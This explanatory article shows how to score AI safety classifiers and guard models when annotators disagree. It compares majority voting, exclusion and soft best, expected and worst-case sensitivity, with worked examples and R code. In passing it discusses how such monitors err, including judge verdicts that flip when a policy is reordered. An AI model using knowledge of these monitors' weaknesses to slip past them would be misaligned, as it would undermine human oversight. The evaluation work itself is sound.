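# Scoring safety classifiers when human labels disagree: best-case, expected and worst-case sensitivity

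## Safety classifiers, human labels and the usual scores

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, classifies prompts to an AI system, or the system's outputs, as harmful or not. A refusal classifier has the narrower task of detecting whether a chatbot's response declines the user's request. Evaluators test both kinds by comparing their classifications with reference labels, which are human judgements of the same texts, and counting the matches and mismatches. The best-known score based on these counts is sensitivity, the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags. Evaluators who use such scores assume that every text has one correct label. When labellers disagree, as they often do about borderline texts, the score depends partly on how the evaluator handles their disagreement.

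### Where the classifiers sit

A guard that reads prompts acts before the main model produces anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard of this type and mentions that a prompt can be blocked, routed elsewhere, logged or escalated for review. Other guards read the finished response and judge it in the context of the prompt. Some guards do both. The guard in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) rates prompts and responses for harm and adds a line indicating whether a response is a refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small model that checks prompt safety, response safety and refusal in a single pass. Harm and refusal need separate labels because a response, such as a recipe for soup, can be neither harmful nor a refusal.

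Researchers also use guards to score red-teaming attacks (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) and to measure refusals on safety benchmarks, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). A classifier's errors then become errors in published safety results. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examined language models that judge the conduct of AI agents and whose verdicts benchmarks treat as ground truth. Moving the exceptions in a written policy to the front, without changing its content, flipped 9.1% of one judge's verdicts, in addition to the flips that came from rerunning an identical prompt. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess.

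One deployed example is the set of separate classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When they detected a request related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (extracting a model's abilities in order to train a competitor), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. In August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks then dropped by about 85% in testing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that by the autumn the classifiers ran on every request to Fable 5 and Fable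 5.1 and covered everything the model read, including files and search results. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check for Claude Opus 5, in which a probe of the model's internal activations screens every request and a second model judges the input and output of whatever the probe flags.

Neither the 5% nor the 85% measures accuracy. A fallback rate counts both correct flags and false alarms, so a large drop could in principle come from fewer false alarms, more missed threats, or both. Anthropic attributes the drop to fewer false alarms and says it verified that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use material. An evaluator needs texts with known labels to measure the two kinds of error.

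### How a test set gets its labels

Labelling starts from a written policy that defines what counts as harmful, and some labels depend on which policy is chosen. In ASSEBench, a collection of agent transcripts that Weng and colleagues used, each transcript has one human label under a strict reading and another under a lenient reading. The two labels differ on about 10% of the transcripts.

Several annotators then apply the policy to each text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two authors independently judged each of the 4,000 posts in *ModerationBench*, taken from the social network Bluesky, as safe or unsafe, and a third settled their disagreements. With only two possible labels, this amounts to a majority vote of three in which the team collects the third vote only when the first two differ. Other teams collect all the votes at the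 outset. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, obtained five crowdworkers' judgements on each of 10,753 tweets, after discarding the work of anyone who scored below 70% on tweets that expert linguists had labelled unanimously.

Labels sometimes come from language models instead of people. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the votes of three commercial language models to label a test set about finance, medicine and law. Co-authors with banking experience checked the financial part, while the medical and legal parts rely on the models' votes.

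Teams usually summarise agreement between annotators with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be low for a rare category even when annotators nearly always agree. For scam posts, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an average of 0.25 on a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, with raw agreement above 97%.

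### The confusion matrix and its four measures

An invented test set of ten outputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Five annotators have voted on each output. The classifier scores each output from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score is at least 0.5.

| Output | Votes for "harmful" | Majority label | Classifier's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | harmful | 0.9 | flagged |
| B | 5 of 5 | harmful | 0.8 | flagged |
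| C | 4 of 5 | harmful | 0.7 | flagged |
| D | 3 of 5 | harmful | 0.4 | not flagged |
| E | 2 of 5 | harmless | 0.7 | flagged |
| F | 1 of 5 | harmless | 0.6 | flagged |
| G | 0 of 5 | harmless | 0.3 | not flagged |
| H | 0 of 5 | harmless | 0.2 | not flagged |
| I | 0 of 5 | harmless | 0.1 | not flagged |
| J | 0 of 5 | harmless | 0.1 | not flagged |

An output's vote share is the fraction of annotators who called it harmful, so D has a vote share of 0.6. Replacing a fraction like this with a yes or no is called hardening. In the table, a majority vote hardens the annotators' votes, and a threshold of 0.5 hardens the classifier's score. Once the votes and the score are both yes-or-no labels, each output falls into one of four cells, and the table of counts for these cells is the confusion matrix.

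| | Harmful by majority | Harmless by majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 true positives (A, B, C) | 2 false positives (E, F) | 5 |
| Not flagged | 1 false negative (D) | 4 true negatives (G to J) | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Four measures follow. Two of them divide by the column totals and two by the row totals:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags: 3/4 = 0.75.
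- Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged: 4/6 = 0.67.
- The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful: 3/5 = 0.60.
- The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmless: 4/5 = 0.80.

Papers on guard models often report only the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is 0.67 here. F1 does not use true negatives, so readers cannot calculate specificity from it.

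The predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the proportion of harmful items in the material. Four outputs in ten are harmful in the example. In their random sample of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found 2.7% unsafe. Suppose the invented classifier kept its sensitivity and specificity on material with that prevalence. Its positive predictive value would be

0.75 × 0.027 / (0.75 × 0.027 + 0.33 × 0.973) ≈ 0.06,

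so that roughly sixteen of every seventeen flags would be false alarms, down from a test-set figure of 0.60. Real results move the same way, if less tidily. Gemini 3.5, the best model in the Bluesky comparison, had a positive predictive value of 0.55 on random posts and 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% of which were unsafe. But its sensitivity rose as well, from 0.67 to 0.97, presumably because the moderated posts were more blatant, and so prevalence cannot account for the whole difference. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence as such. They do depend on how hard the harmful and harmless items in the test set are, and contested outputs matter for exactly that reason.

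### Two ways to deal with a contested output

An output is contested if the annotators did not all give it the same label. In the example, C, D, E and F are contested. Evaluators usually either drop contested outputs from the test set or use the majority label.

Dropping the contested outputs leaves A, B and G to J. The classifier flags both of the remaining harmful outputs and none of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 2/2 and its specificity is 4/4. These scores leave out all three of its errors, which were on contested outputs.

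Something similar happens with real data. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers on HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three annotators. Their standard model was right on about 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the contested ones. Contested posts made up half of the test set, so its overall accuracy was 69%. An evaluator who had excluded them would have reported about 80%. However, part of the gap may come from the reference labels rather than the model, because the "correct" answer on most contested posts rests on a two-to-one vote, which one annotator's change of mind could overturn.

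The share of material that exclusion removes varies a good deal. Leonardelli and colleagues found that all five annotators agreed on only 43% of their tweets; another 29% split four to one and 28% three to two. They had picked many tweets on which a panel of five preliminary classifiers disagreed, so disagreement is probably much less common in ordinary traffic (the classifiers were unanimous on about 92% of the original pool). Choi and colleagues discarded 4.8% of their generated domain-specific samples because no two of the three models had chosen the same harm category. That rule removes a text even if all three models consider it unsafe, provided each chooses a different category.

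Excluding contested outputs makes sense if the annotators split because one of them misread the text, since the disagreement then reflects a labelling error. A score on the unanimous outputs also shows whether the classifier gets the clear cases right. But it is a poor guide to performance in use, because deployed classifiers receive borderline prompts too. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore argued for including more ambiguous cases in test sets.

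Majority voting keeps every output but discards the margin of the vote, so a 3–2 vote for "harmful" counts the same in the confusion matrix as a 5–0 vote. The invented classifier caught A, which all five annotators called harmful, and missed D, which three did. If it had missed A and caught D, its sensitivity would still be 0.75, although most people would regard it as the worse classifier. A classifier that matched every majority label in the example would score 1.00 on all four measures, even though it contradicted 6 of the 50 individual votes. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Gordon and others (2021), who also concluded that scores against aggregated labels overstate performance on subjective tasks.

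The distortion can also count against the classifier. Missing D lowers its sensitivity by a quarter, as much as missing A would, even though two of the five annotators thought D was harmless. Whichever way the distortion goes, majority voting hides how many of the successes and failures were close calls. A high overall kappa does not reveal them either. The two annotators of *ModerationBench* reached a kappa of 0.813 across the benchmark. When Majumdar and colleagues later took posts on which two AI models had chosen different labels, and had two authors independently pick the better decision, kappa was 0.27. A majority label also does not record why the annotators split. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes, vague policy wording and real differences in values, and object that majority voting conflates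 them.

Hardening also causes trouble on the classifier's side. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", but the benchmarks have only two labels, so the Qwen Team scored it once with "controversial" counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. For the largest version of the model, F1 on ToxicChat prompts was 68.9 when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 82.8 when it counted as safe. On Aegis, the order was reversed, with scores of 91.4 and 76.0. The team's published average uses the better of the two scores for each benchmark, but an operator who must choose one setting for all traffic can't do that.

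An alternative is to keep the fractions. In 2013 Beleites, Salzer and Sergo extended sensitivity and specificity to reference cases that belong only partly to a class. With their approach, output D could enter the calculation with a membership of 0.6 in the harmful class, whereas majority voting gives it a membership of 1 and exclusion drops it. Sensitivity then has a best-case, an expected and a worst-case value instead of a single one. Whether these describe a safety classifier better than the usual scores do is an open question, as is what they would mean to someone deciding whether to deploy it. The answers depend largely on what the 0.6 represents, since three votes out of five could mean that the output is moderately harmful, or that it is simply harmful and two annotators misjudged it.

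## How the three sensitivities are calculated

### Brain tumours and borderline tissue

The measures come from research on brain surgery. Astrocytomas are brain tumours that grow into the surrounding tissue without a clearly visible edge. Surgeons can remove a wide margin around tumours elsewhere in the body, but in the brain this would destroy tissue the patient needs. In *Raman spectroscopic grading of astrocytoma tissues*, Beleites, Geiger and colleagues (2011) therefore tested whether Raman spectroscopy, which identifies tissue from the way it scatters laser light, could one day help surgeons find the border. Their classifier graded each measured spot as normal tissue, which the surgeon must leave; low-grade tumour, which should be removed if possible; or high-grade tumour, which must be removed.

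Many spots did not fit into one class. A single measurement covered roughly a thousand cells, so it could include both tumour and normal cells. Some tissue was in transition between grades, and sometimes the pathologist who supplied the reference diagnosis was unsure. In *Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships*, Beleites, Salzer and Sergo (2013) expressed these cases as partial memberships. Tissue between grades II and III belonged half to the low-grade class and half to the high-grade class. Tissue with a few tumour cells among normal ones counted as 0.05 tumour and 0.95 normal, as did tissue in which the pathologist could not tell whether there were any tumour cells.

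The data set held 37,015 spectra from 80 patients, but only 19,906, from 53 patients, had a reference diagnosis that put them wholly in one class. Leaving out the others would have removed almost half of the spectra and a third of the patients, including the borderline samples. Those samples mattered most, because the instrument was meant to find a border and they were examples of it. Beleites and her co-authors therefore needed a sensitivity measure that could accept a reference of 0.5. An evaluator who wants to keep contested outputs in a safety test set needs the same kind of measure, although a guard model must also get a very large number of clear cases right.

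### One formula with three kinds of overlap

Let r be an item's reference membership in a class and p the membership that the classifier predicts. Output D in the table of ten outputs, for example, has r = 0.6, because three of five annotators called it harmful, and p = 0.4, the classifier's score. The general formula for sensitivity is

Sens(r, p) = Σ Z(r, p) / Σ r,

where both sums run over all items in the test set. Z(r, p) is the overlap, meaning the part of an item that the reference and the classifier both assign to the class. If r and p can only be 0 or 1, Z is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the formula gives ordinary sensitivity.

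With fractions, r and p no longer determine the overlap. Beleites and colleagues use three versions of Z:

- best case: Z = min(r, p), the smaller of the two memberships
- expected: Z = r × p
- worst case: Z = max(r + p − 1, 0), the amount by which the two memberships together exceed 1, or zero if they don't

They illustrate these with a measured spot in which half of the cells are cancerous (r = 0.5), while the classifier reports a cancerous fraction of p = 0.8. If the spot contains ten cells, five are cancerous and the classifier takes eight to be cancerous, but the instrument is not sharp enough to show which eight. In the best case, the eight include all five cancerous cells, and the overlap is 0.5. In the worst case, they include all five normal cells and only three cancerous ones, and the overlap is 0.3. If the eight are scattered at random, each cell has a 0.5 × 0.8 chance of being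 both cancerous and among the eight, so the expected overlap is 0.4. Dividing each overlap by r gives the spot a best-case sensitivity of 1.0, an expected sensitivity of 0.8 and a worst-case sensitivity of 0.6.

The three versions agree whenever r or p is 0 or 1. For r = 1, they all equal p. The gap between best and worst case, here called the soft range, therefore comes only from items where r and p are both strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these items are completely uninformative: for an output with r = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 0.4, so its sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 1. This happens whenever r ≤ p ≤ 1 − r, which covers a quarter of all possible pairs of r and p.

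A test set's sensitivity is the average of its single-item sensitivities, weighted by r. Expected sensitivity uses the product version, in which each single-item sensitivity is r × p / r = p. It is therefore the classifier's average score on harmful material, with each contested output counted in proportion to its membership. Likewise, expected specificity is the average of 1 − p, weighted by 1 − r.

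### Why the minimum and maximum are the limits

The best-case and worst-case overlaps are the Fréchet bounds on a joint probability. If two events have probabilities r and p, the probability that both happen cannot be larger than either one, so the upper bound is min(r, p). The probability that at least one happens is r + p minus the probability of both. Since this cannot exceed 1, the probability of both must be at least r + p − 1. It also cannot be negative, so the lower bound is max(0, r + p − 1). *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states Maurice Fréchet's general theorem, published in 1951, for any two random quantities whose separate distributions are known. Pairing high values of one quantity with high values of the other gives the upper bound, and pairing high values with low ones gives the lower bound.

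Neither bound can be tightened without more information. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) proves this for yes-or-no events in a medical setting, where the joint probability concerns the same person's outcomes with and without a treatment, and nobody can observe both. Applied to the overlap, the proof shows that the joint probability equals min(r, p) exactly when one of the two events never happens without the other. It equals the lower bound exactly when the two events never happen together or at least one of them happens in every case.

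The product r × p lies between the bounds and is correct if the two events are independent within each item, however strongly r and p are related across the test set. In the tumour example, independence means that the classifier's eight cells are no more likely to be cancerous than any other cells in the same spot. A good classifier with a sharper instrument would presumably do better than that, so the "expected" value, which is an expectation given only r and p, may well be too low for mixed tissue. A chatbot's output has no cells, and whether independence is a sensible assumption there depends on what its vote share represents.

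### Forerunners in remote sensing

Mapmakers met the same problem earlier, because one pixel of a satellite image can cover part of a forest and part of a field. Binaghi, Brivio and colleagues (1999), in *A Fuzzy Set-Based Accuracy Assessment of Soft Classifications*, used fuzzy set theory to extend the confusion matrix to soft classifiers and soft reference data. The standard version of "and" in fuzzy set theory is the minimum. By 2006, both multiplication and the minimum were in use. Pontius and Cheuk (2006), in *A generalized cross-tabulation matrix to compare soft-classified maps at multiple resolutions*, found difficulties with each and proposed a composite rule. Silván-Cárdenas and Wang (2008), in *Sub-pixel confusion–uncertainty matrix for assessing soft classifications*, reported the confusion between classes as an interval when there was no unique solution.

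The closest earlier work is *Range of categorical associations for comparison of maps with mixed pixels*, by Pontius and Connors (2009). They calculated a "greatest", a "random" and a "least" matrix by considering how the land types could be arranged within each pixel, the same reasoning as in the picture of the ten cells. Beleites and colleagues credit an earlier lecture by the two geographers with introducing the worst-case formula to this field.

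The 2013 paper's main addition was an argument for reporting both ends of the range. People who used soft confusion matrices had mostly taken the minimum and looked only at the cells where reference and prediction agree, which always gives the highest score compatible with the data. Beleites and her co-authors considered this much optimistic bias unacceptable for a classifier that would help decide whether to cut out brain tissue. They also showed how to calculate all four of the usual measures from the same formula.

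### Specificity and the predictive values

An output that belongs to the harmful class with membership r belongs to the harmless class with membership 1 − r. Specificity is the sensitivity for harmless outputs, so it needs no formula of its own:

- Specificity: Spec(r, p) = Sens(1 − r, 1 − p)
- Positive predictive value: PPV(r, p) = Sens(p, r)
- Negative predictive value: NPV(r, p) = Sens(1 − p, 1 − r)

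The formula for positive predictive value swaps r and p because it divides by everything the classifier called harmful instead of everything that is harmful. Any of the three overlaps can be used in each formula, so every measure has a best-case, an expected and a worst-case value.

### A worked example with 100 outputs

An invented test set of 100 outputs is large enough to show how the measures behave. The letters now stand for four groups of outputs, and every output in a group has the same vote share r and classifier score p. The last three columns give the overlap for a single output.

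| Group | Outputs | r | p | Best: min(r, p) | Expected: r × p | Worst: max(r + p − 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| C | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The denominator of sensitivity is the sum of r, which is 20 × 1 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 30. The test set thus contains the equivalent of 30 harmful outputs. Multiplying each overlap by the size of its group gives the numerators:

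- best case: 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, so sensitivity is 27/30 = 0.90
- expected: 18 + 4.2 + 1.2 = 23.4, so sensitivity is 23.4/30 = 0.78
- worst case: 18 + 3 + 0 = 21, so sensitivity is 21/30 = 0.70

For specificity, the memberships in the harmless class are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and they add up to 70. The classifier's scores for "harmless" are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Group A contributes nothing, since its outputs have no membership in the harmless class:

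- best case: 3 + 6 + 54 = 63, so specificity is 63/70 = 0.90
- expected: 1.2 + 4.2 + 54 = 59.4, so specificity is 59.4/70 = 0.85
- worst case: 0 + 3 + 54 = 57, so specificity is 57/70 = 0.81

The predictive values use the same numerators but divide by the sum of the scores, which is 34 for "harmful" and 66 for "harmless". A complete soft confusion matrix for each case looks like this:

| | Best | Expected | Worst |
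|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 27 | 23.4 | 21 |
| False negatives | 3 | 6.6 | 9 |
| False positives | 7 | 10.6 | 13 |
| True negatives | 63 | 59.4 | 57 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

From the worst case to the best, true positives and true negatives both rise by 6. The totals of r and p are fixed, so putting more of the classifier's "harmful" score on truly harmful material also puts more of its "harmless" score on harmless material. The best sensitivity and the best specificity can therefore occur together. The range for specificity is narrower (0.09 against 0.20) only because 6 is a smaller share of 70 than of 30. In most safety test sets that resemble real traffic, harmful outputs are a small minority, so the two ranges would differ much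 more in width.

The optimistic matrix uses the minimum only for the two correct cells. The minimum gives the largest possible value of any cell, so using it for the error cells too would mix best-case successes with worst-case errors. The false negatives would be the sum of min(r, 1 − p), which is 9, and adding the 27 true positives would give 36 harmful outputs in a test set that has 30. Beleites and colleagues instead use the worst-case formula for the error cells. For the pessimistic matrix, they use the worst-case formula for the correct cells and the minimum for the error cells. The table above follows these rules.

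The usual methods give very different results for the same classifier. With a majority vote on the labels and a threshold of 0.5 on the scores, groups A and B are harmful and flagged, groups C and D are harmless and unflagged, and sensitivity and specificity are both 1.00. Excluding the contested groups B and C also gives 1.00 for both. The difference comes partly from the contested outputs and partly from clear cases where the classifier's score is not exactly 0 or 1. For example, if all the annotators called an output harmful and the classifier scored it 0.9, the soft calculation counts 0.9 of a true positive, while the hardened calculation counts a full one.

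### What a perfect classifier would score

An expected sensitivity of 0.78 sounds mediocre. But the obvious standard of comparison, 1.00, is the wrong one. Suppose that a different classifier reproduced every vote share exactly, with p = r for all 100 outputs. For group B the overlaps would be 0.6, 0.36 and 0.2, and for group C 0.4, 0.16 and 0. The totals would be

- best case: 20 + 6 + 4 = 30, so sensitivity is 1.00
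- expected: 20 + 3.6 + 1.6 = 25.2, so sensitivity is 0.84
- worst case: 20 + 2 + 0 = 22, so sensitivity is 0.73

Specificity would be 1.00, 0.93 and 0.89. Even a classifier that agreed with the annotators in every detail would have an expected sensitivity of 0.84, because some of the labels are fractions. The invented classifier's 0.78 is only 0.06 below that ceiling. A report of soft sensitivities should therefore show the values for perfect agreement next to the classifier's own. Without them, readers cannot compare scores from two test sets with different amounts of disagreement. An evaluator can calculate them before running any classifier, because they depend only on the reference labels.

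Beleites and colleagues write that expected sensitivity cannot exceed the value for perfect reproduction, but taken literally this is wrong. A classifier that gave every output a score of 1 would have a sensitivity of 1.00 in all three versions, though its specificity would be zero. A classifier can also beat perfect reproduction on both expected measures at once. If we start from p = r, then raise the scores in group B from 0.6 to 1 and lower those in group C from 0.4 to 0, expected sensitivity rises from 0.84 to 26/30 = 0.87 and expected specificity from 0.93 to 66/70 = 0.94. An evaluator who chose between classifiers on these two numbers would prefer the one with the exaggerated scores. The ceiling is best understood as the score of a classifier that matches the annotators, which a classifier that doesn't match them may exceed.

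The best-case value has a related weakness. Because min(r, p) equals r whenever p is at least r, a classifier gets a best-case sensitivity of 1.00 if it never scores an output below its vote share, even if it scores every output far above it.

### Results for the tumour classifier

Beleites and colleagues tested their tumour classifier with cross-validation. They divided the patients into eight parts, trained on seven, tested on the eighth, and repeated the procedure 125 times with different divisions. The next table shows the average sensitivities, the values for perfect reproduction, and the sensitivity on the unambiguous spectra alone, where the three versions are equal.

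| Tissue | Worst | Expected | Best | Ceiling, worst | Ceiling, expected | Unambiguous spectra only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Low-grade tumour | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| High-grade tumour | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The best-case ceiling is always 1.00. Low-grade tumour has by far the widest range, 0.25 compared with 0.08 for normal tissue, because it borders both other classes and so has the most ambiguous labels. It also has the lowest expected sensitivity, which the team attributes to its position between the other two.

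Low-grade tumour is harder for the classifier to recognise as well as harder to label. The last column shows that even on spectra with unambiguous labels, the classifier's sensitivity to low-grade tumour is much lower than its sensitivity to the other two classes. Expected sensitivity falls short of its ceiling by nearly the same amount for all three classes: 0.33 for normal tissue, 0.34 for low-grade tumour and 0.32 for high-grade tumour. Those shortfalls alone would suggest that only the low-grade labels are worse. An evaluator with a contested category of harm could likewise check both the ceiling and the score on clear cases, with no extra work.

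Expected specificities were 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, with ceilings between 0.91 and 0.95. The range for each specificity was narrower than 0.1, for the same reason as in the worked example. The team did not report predictive values because the mix of tissues in the data set did not reflect what surgeons would encounter.

The ranges don't include the uncertainty from having only 80 patients. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores consistent with the labels for these samples, and a different set of patients could produce scores outside the range.

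### What hardening changes

Beleites and her co-authors also calculated ordinary sensitivities by assigning each spectrum entirely to the class the classifier considered most probable. They did this only for the unambiguous spectra, because ordinary sensitivity isn't defined for the others. The results were 0.86 for normal, 0.66 for low-grade and 0.81 for high-grade tissue. The soft sensitivities for the same spectra and classifier, in the last column of the table, are about 0.2 lower. A spectrum of normal tissue with a predicted membership of 0.7 in that class counts as a full success in the ordinary calculation, but as 0.7 of one in the soft calculation. Soft sensitivities are therefore not comparable with the ordinary ones in most published evaluations, even on test sets without disagreement.

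Hardening also made the scores less stable. A small change in the training data can flip a hardened prediction near the threshold from 0 to 1, but it moves the soft score only slightly. Over the 125 repetitions, the variance of sensitivity was about 60% higher with hardening for high-grade tumour and about 550% higher for low-grade tumour. Hardening can instead lower the variance if the threshold is so extreme that nearly all predictions fall on one side of it. It makes little difference if the classifier's scores are already close to 0 or 1.

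The figure of 550% is probably too high. The paper's supplementary material gives standard deviations of 0.017, 0.012 and 0.008 for the soft sensitivities on unambiguous spectra, which correspond to variances of roughly 2.9, 1.4 and 0.6 ten-thousandths. The paper's comparison instead uses soft variances of 1.64, 0.64 and 0.52 in the same units, which match the standard deviations for the full data set. It therefore seems to compare hardened scores on the unambiguous spectra with soft scores on all the spectra, of which there are nearly twice as many. By the supplementary figures, hardening still nearly tripled the variance for low-grade tumour, the class with the most borderline cases, and raised it by about a third for high-grade tumour, but left it about the same for normal tissue.

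### Measures based on the size of the error

The three sensitivities give no simple answer to the question of how far the classifier's scores are from the reference. For that, Beleites and colleagues propose another set of measures. They subtract the expected overlap under perfect reproduction, r × r, from the observed expected overlap, r × p. The difference is r × (p − r), which is the classifier's error weighted by the reference membership. Taking absolute values, so that scores that are too high don't cancel scores that are too low, they define

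Sens_MAE = 1 − Σ r × |p − r| / Σ r.

MAE stands for mean absolute error. A version with squared errors takes the root of the weighted mean (RMSE, root mean squared error):

Sens_RMSE = 1 − √(Σ r × (p − r)² / Σ r).

Specificity uses the weights 1 − r instead of r, and the predictive values use p and 1 − p. A classifier that reproduces the vote shares exactly always scores 1.00, so these measures need no separate ceiling. Exaggerating a vote share lowers the score.

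In the example, every one of the 100 scores is off by exactly 0.1, so all the absolute-error and squared-error measures are 0.90. The two kinds of measure differ when the errors are unequal. Suppose the classifier gave 18 of the 20 outputs in group A a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, completely missing two unanimously harmful outputs. The total score in group A is still 18, so best-case, expected and worst-case sensitivity remain 0.90, 0.78 and 0.70. Sens_MAE also stays at 0.90. But the weighted squared errors now add up to 2 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 2.1, and Sens_RMSE drops to 1 − √(2.1/30) = 0.74. Ordinary sensitivity, with labels and scores both hardened, would fall from 1.00 to 28/30 = 0.93. The difference between slight underconfidence on twenty harmful outputs and a complete miss on two of them is clearly important for a safety classifier, but Sens_RMSE is the only soft sensitivity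 that reflects it.

No error can exceed 1, so the weighted RMSE lies between the weighted MAE and the square root of the MAE. An RMSE close to the MAE means the errors are of similar size, and one close to the square root means a few gross errors account for most of the total. For the tumour classifier, Sens_MAE was 0.65, 0.58 and 0.65 for normal, low-grade and high-grade tissue, with specificities of 0.83, 0.73 and 0.82. Sens_RMSE was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.57, which is closer to Sens_MAE than to the lower limit of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.41. The team concluded that the classifier made many small errors and few gross ones.

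The name "sensitivity" fits the weighted errors less well than it fits the three overlaps. If the classifier gives a score of 1 to an output with r = 0.6, Sens_MAE goes down even though the classifier has missed nothing harmful, so an operator should not read it as a measure of how much harmful material gets past a guard. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Spectroscopic Data in R and Validation of Soft Classifiers*, Beleites, Krafft and colleagues base the choice of measure on what the labels mean. They use the overlaps if a partial membership expresses uncertainty about the class, and the weighted errors if it expresses a mixture of classes. The 2013 paper is less strict and applies both sets of measures to the same tumour data, which contain both kinds of label.

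### Software

Claudia Beleites wrote a package for the statistics language R, softclassval, that calculates all of these measures. Its manual, Beleites (2024), in *Soft Classification Performance Measures*, lists the functions `sens`, `spec`, `ppv` and `npv`, each of which takes the reference, the prediction and the name of an operator:

| Operator | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `weak` or `gdl` | min(r, p) | best case |
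| `prd` | r × p | expected |
| `strong` or `luk` | max(r + p − 1, 0) | worst case |
| `and` | r × p, only for values of 0 or 1 | ordinary, crisp measures |
| `wMAE`, `wRMSE` | r × \|p − r\|, r × (p − r)² | weighted errors |

The abbreviations `gdl` and `luk` refer to the logicians Gödel and Łukasiewicz. The default operator is `prd`, so a user who does not specify one gets only the expected value, without a range. The package excludes items with missing predictions from the calculation. When a guard model fails to return a verdict, an evaluator may prefer to count the failure as a miss.

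CRAN, the main repository for R packages, archived softclassval on 14 May 2026, according to the CRANhaven entry for Beleites (2026), *Soft Classification Performance Measures*. CRANhaven keeps recently archived packages available, and the latest version, 1.1.0 from October 2024, still passed its automatic checks there. The instructions in softclassval's *Install stable version* also cover installation from a downloaded source file. But the formulas are short enough to use without the package. In plain R, these lines reproduce the three sensitivities of the worked example:

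```r
n <- c(20, 10, 10, 60)
r <- rep(c(1, 0.6, 0.4, 0), n)
p <- rep(c(0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1), n)

sum(pmin(r, p)) / sum(r)          # best case: 0.90
sum(r * p) / sum(r)               # expected: 0.78
sum(pmax(r + p - 1, 0)) / sum(r)  # worst case: 0.70
```

Replacing `p` with `r` in the last three lines gives the ceilings, and replacing `r` with `1 - r` and `p` with `1 - p` gives the specificities.

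## What a split vote means, and how to turn it into a partial label

The formulas for soft sensitivity work with any reference membership r between 0 and 1. When three of five annotators call an output harmful, the obvious choice is r = 0.6. That number could be the probability that the output is harmful, the proportion of the output that is harmful, or the proportion of people who consider it harmful. Which meaning applies affects how an evaluator should calculate r and whether a best and a worst case make sense.

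### Three readings of a 3–2 vote

Beleites and colleagues use partial labels for both uncertainty and mixtures. In one tissue sample, the pathologist could not tell whether an area was healthy brain membrane or dead tumour tissue. The team labelled it half normal and half high-grade tumour, although it could only be one or the other. Most of the rest of the sample was a real mixture of low-grade tumour and some normal cells, which the team labelled 0.9 and 0.1. The team treats disagreement within a panel of pathologists as uncertainty. This makes sense for tumours, since tissue either contains tumour cells or doesn't, and a better test could show which pathologist was right.

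When annotators judge harm, a third possibility is that they agree on everything an output contains and on what a reader could do with it, but disagree about where harm begins, which no better test would settle.

Suppose a chatbot explains the history of the pin tumbler lock and then how to pick one, and three of five annotators call the response harmful. The vote could mean any of the following.

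| Reading | Meaning of r = 0.6 | Effect of further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about one true class | There is a 60% chance that the response is harmful | A reliable ruling moves r to 0 or 1 |
| Mixture | 60% of the response is harmful, or all of it is moderately harmful | Labelling each sentence shows which parts are harmful, if any part is |
| Lasting disagreement | 60% of people consider the response harmful | More annotators make r more precise but leave it between 0 and 1 |

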